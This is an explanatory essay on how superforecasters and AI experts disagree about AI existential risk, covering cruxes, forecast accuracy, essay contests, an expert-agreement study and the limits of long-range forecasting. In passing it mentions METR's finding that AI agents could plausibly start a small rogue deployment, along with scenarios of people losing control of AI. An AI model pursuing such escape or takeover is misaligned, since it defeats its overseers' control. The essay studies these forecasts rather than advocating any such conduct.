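The METR question was the best at bringing the two sides together, but it would shrink the gap between a typical pair only from 22.7 points to 21.5, and the gap would stay above 20 points whatever METR found. A yes would, however, make the sceptics think the danger ten times as great. METR's finding in 2026 that AI agents could plausibly start a small rogue deployment came closer to a yes than one would expect from a 1% forecast, but the question is still open.

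For each side, the most informative question was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The sceptics would completely ignore a change of mind among safety researchers. Rosenberg and colleagues think people look to their own side mostly because they expect peers they trust to change their minds only for a good reason. That is sensible for each person, but a group whose members all wait for one another may be slow to react to new evidence.

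Several popular topics were useless as cruxes. Faster American economic growth or a law requiring tests of AI systems would not have changed the forecast of the median member of either group at all. To find better questions, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 AI specialists and three superforecasters for *Conditional Trees*, which produced 75 candidates. People who accept the same measurement can still disagree about what it implies, so METR (2025), with the institute's help, asked eight experts and ten superforecasters what would follow if AI took over AI research.

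### When, more than whether

The two groups agreed on more than their estimates for 2100 suggest. Both thought it about 90% likely that by then AI would outperform people at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work. The sceptics saw a 30% chance, and the worried group a 40% chance, of at least one very bad outcome from AI over the next thousand years, such as the loss of half the population or widespread misery.

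The two groups disagreed about when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future. The median worried participant expected this in 2045, and the median sceptic in 2450. The sceptics expected people to stay in charge for about 350 years after machines had overtaken them at nearly all mental work. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* lists the reasons for this delay among the questions the researchers could not fully answer.

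This stemmed from a disagreement over what counts as evidence. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and distrusted arguments with many theoretical steps. The worried group started from the extinction of many large animals after humans arrived. One reader of the results suggested that the worried group relied on theory because anyone predicting a break with the past has precedent against them. Another thought this was probably true, but replied that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, so the worried group's failure to persuade people with good forecasting records was a very bad sign for its case. The reply is fair, because having to argue against precedent explains why the worried group needed a long argument but gives no reason to think the argument is right.

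If the dispute is mainly about timing, then how fast AI improves should be strong evidence about who is right. Superforecasters more than quadrupled their estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 when the tournament's organisers told them to assume AGI by 2070. But their estimate was still only about 1%, because most of them also thought it would be very hard to kill everybody.

### How the early forecasts have fared

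By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's short-term questions had answers. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, both groups had underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more so. Language models did much better than expected on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and comprehension of long texts. The superforecasters had expected an AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035 and the experts in 2030, but systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that standard in July 2025.

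Across all subjects, however, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that neither the superforecasters nor the experts did better. This is awkward both for those who dismissed the experts because superforecasters have better records and for those who expected the experts to be more accurate.

The errors about AI should make the superforecasters' low estimates less convincing, though by less than it might seem. Progress in coding was one of the questions that barely changed either side's estimates in the 2024 study. Forecasts of slow AI progress can also be proved wrong within three years, while nobody can show before 2100 that an estimate of extinction risk was exaggerated.

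The institute now puts its questions repeatedly to a panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reports the results of a survey in April and May. The survey defined AGI as a commercially available system that beats nine in ten professionals at nearly all the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert thought there was an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. If so, the median expert expected this to happen by 2050 and the median superforecaster by 2047.

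The 2050 date assumes that AGI arrives this century, but readers can easily mistake it for the date by which experts think AGI is more likely than not. Someone who gives AGI an 80% chance of arriving this century, and a 50% chance of arriving by 2050 if it does, gives it a 40% chance of arriving by 2050. The question is also about what panellists will say, which may differ from what is true. The discussion under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* shows that the institute revised its report after a critic showed that it had misdescribed answers to an earlier question of this kind.

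The survey also asked about AI's effect on society by 2040, on a ten-point scale where electricity scores 8 and agriculture 9. Among people who had answered the same question nine months earlier, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, halving the gap between them. The question was about AI's importance rather than its danger, but events had brought the two groups closer together, while two months of debate had hardly done so for the 22 participants.

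AI is still progressing faster than the panel expected. The panel forecast that by the end of 2026, AI would be able to complete, 80% of the time, software tasks that take a human expert about three and a half hours. Before the survey closed, METR measured a new Anthropic model at three hours and six minutes on this measure.

### Paying to be persuaded

In September 2022 the Future Fund, financed by the founders of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, offered up to $1.5 million for arguments that would substantially change its estimates about AI. It thought that if somebody built AGI by 2070, there was a 15% chance that people would lose control of it and suffer an existential catastrophe. FTX went bankrupt that November, and the fund's staff resigned before they could judge the entries.

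Open Philanthropy ran a smaller contest in 2023 and divided $225,000 among six essays. Most of the winners argued that the danger was smaller or more distant than the funder believed. Basil Halperin, Zachary Mazlish and Trevor Chow pointed out that people who expected either an AI boom or extinction would have less reason to save, which would push up long-term interest rates. Rates were low, so investors evidently expected neither. This is a clever way to find out what investors believe, but they may not have considered either possibility.

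Open Philanthropy said that its judges did not agree with everything in the winning essays, and it did not announce any change in its estimates. Its spending on technical AI safety research more than tripled between 2024 and 2025. The essays may have moved some of its staff by a few points, but outsiders could not tell. Open Philanthropy was both the audience the essays had to persuade and the judge of whether they had. It would have learned more, and shown others more, if every judge had published an estimate before and after reading each essay, as the institute's 22 participants did.

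### Asking experts to rank the work

Even people who agree that AI is dangerous may disagree about what to do. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked experienced safety researchers at Anthropic to score AI-written research proposals from 1 to 5. Four researchers scored each set of proposals alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The study mainly tested whether AI models could judge research as well as people, but it also shows how far the people agreed.

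Before the discussions, the researchers agreed about which of two proposals was better 53% of the time, barely better than chance. Counting only the judgements that researchers felt strongly about after discussion raised this to 68%. Baig and colleagues then narrowed the set to the 92 pairs whose scores differed by at least two points, and estimated agreement on these at 77%. The best AI model matched the experts' labels 60% of the time.

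The improvement was probably not just politeness, because the comparison was with the two researchers in the other discussion. Some of the early disagreements came from misreading a proposal, which a conversation can correct, and others were about whether a technique would work. A funder can copy the method cheaply, but it cannot exclude close calls as the benchmark did, because most applications near the funding cut-off are close calls. For those, the figure may be closer to 53% than 77%.

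Agreement is also only a proxy for good judgement. All the labels came from people who already work on AI safety, so they could share a mistake, as MIRI would say most of the field does. To test for that, someone would have to fund some proposals that the experts ranked low and, several years later, compare their results with those of proposals ranked high.

### Forecasting what has never happened

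The most basic objection to all these methods is that nobody has a track record on unprecedented events. In the best-known forecasting tournaments, the average question was open for 214 days. Tetlock found that experts' 25-year forecasts can beat simple extrapolation on some questions, but are far less accurate than their two-year forecasts. Those questions were about slow changes in world politics, which have many precedents. One of the sceptics in the 2024 study called long-term forecasts of this sort "very unreliable".

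One reply is reciprocal scoring, which *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* describes and the tournament used for its long-range questions. Skilled forecasters predict one another's judgements, so the organisers can score them immediately instead of waiting until 2100. The method works if careful people who look at the evidence independently tend to end up near the truth. But if two groups both believe the risk is 1% when it is really 10%, they will predict each other perfectly and win the prize. In the tournament, the people who were best at this gave lower estimates of every risk. They may have reasoned better or just had more conventional opinions.

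The institute also hopes to learn, over decades, whether people who forecast well for 2024 also forecast well for 2030 and 2050. That would be valuable, but it would never settle the question that matters most, the risk of human extinction. The superforecasters put the chance that humanity survives to 2100 at 99%, and the experts put it at 94%. If humanity does survive, an observer who began by thinking the two estimates equally credible should lower the probability that the experts were right only from 50% to 49%.

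Karger answers that governments already act on forecasts of these risks without stating them, and that publishing the numbers lets people see where they disagree. Central banks have similarly tracked economists' inflation forecasts for decades. This is a good reason to collect the numbers but a weaker reason to trust them, because inflation forecasters soon find out how wrong they were, unlike forecasters of these risks.

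Settling the dispute may matter less to a funder than it first appears. Suppose a $10 million grant would cut the existential risk from AI by a thousandth of its current level. At the worried group's estimate of 20%, the grant removes two basis points of risk at $5 million each, which just passes Sempere's strictest test. At the sceptics' 0.12%, each basis point costs about $830 million, but by Rethink Priorities' estimate the grant would still do several times as much good per dollar as malaria nets. The sceptics did not think a low estimate meant that the problem could wait. One of them wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk", and when the tournament's organisers asked how to spend an extra $10,000 on preventing catastrophes, both groups gave AI the largest share. The thousandth is the weakest number in the calculation because it is invented, and a real funder would have to guess it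 too.
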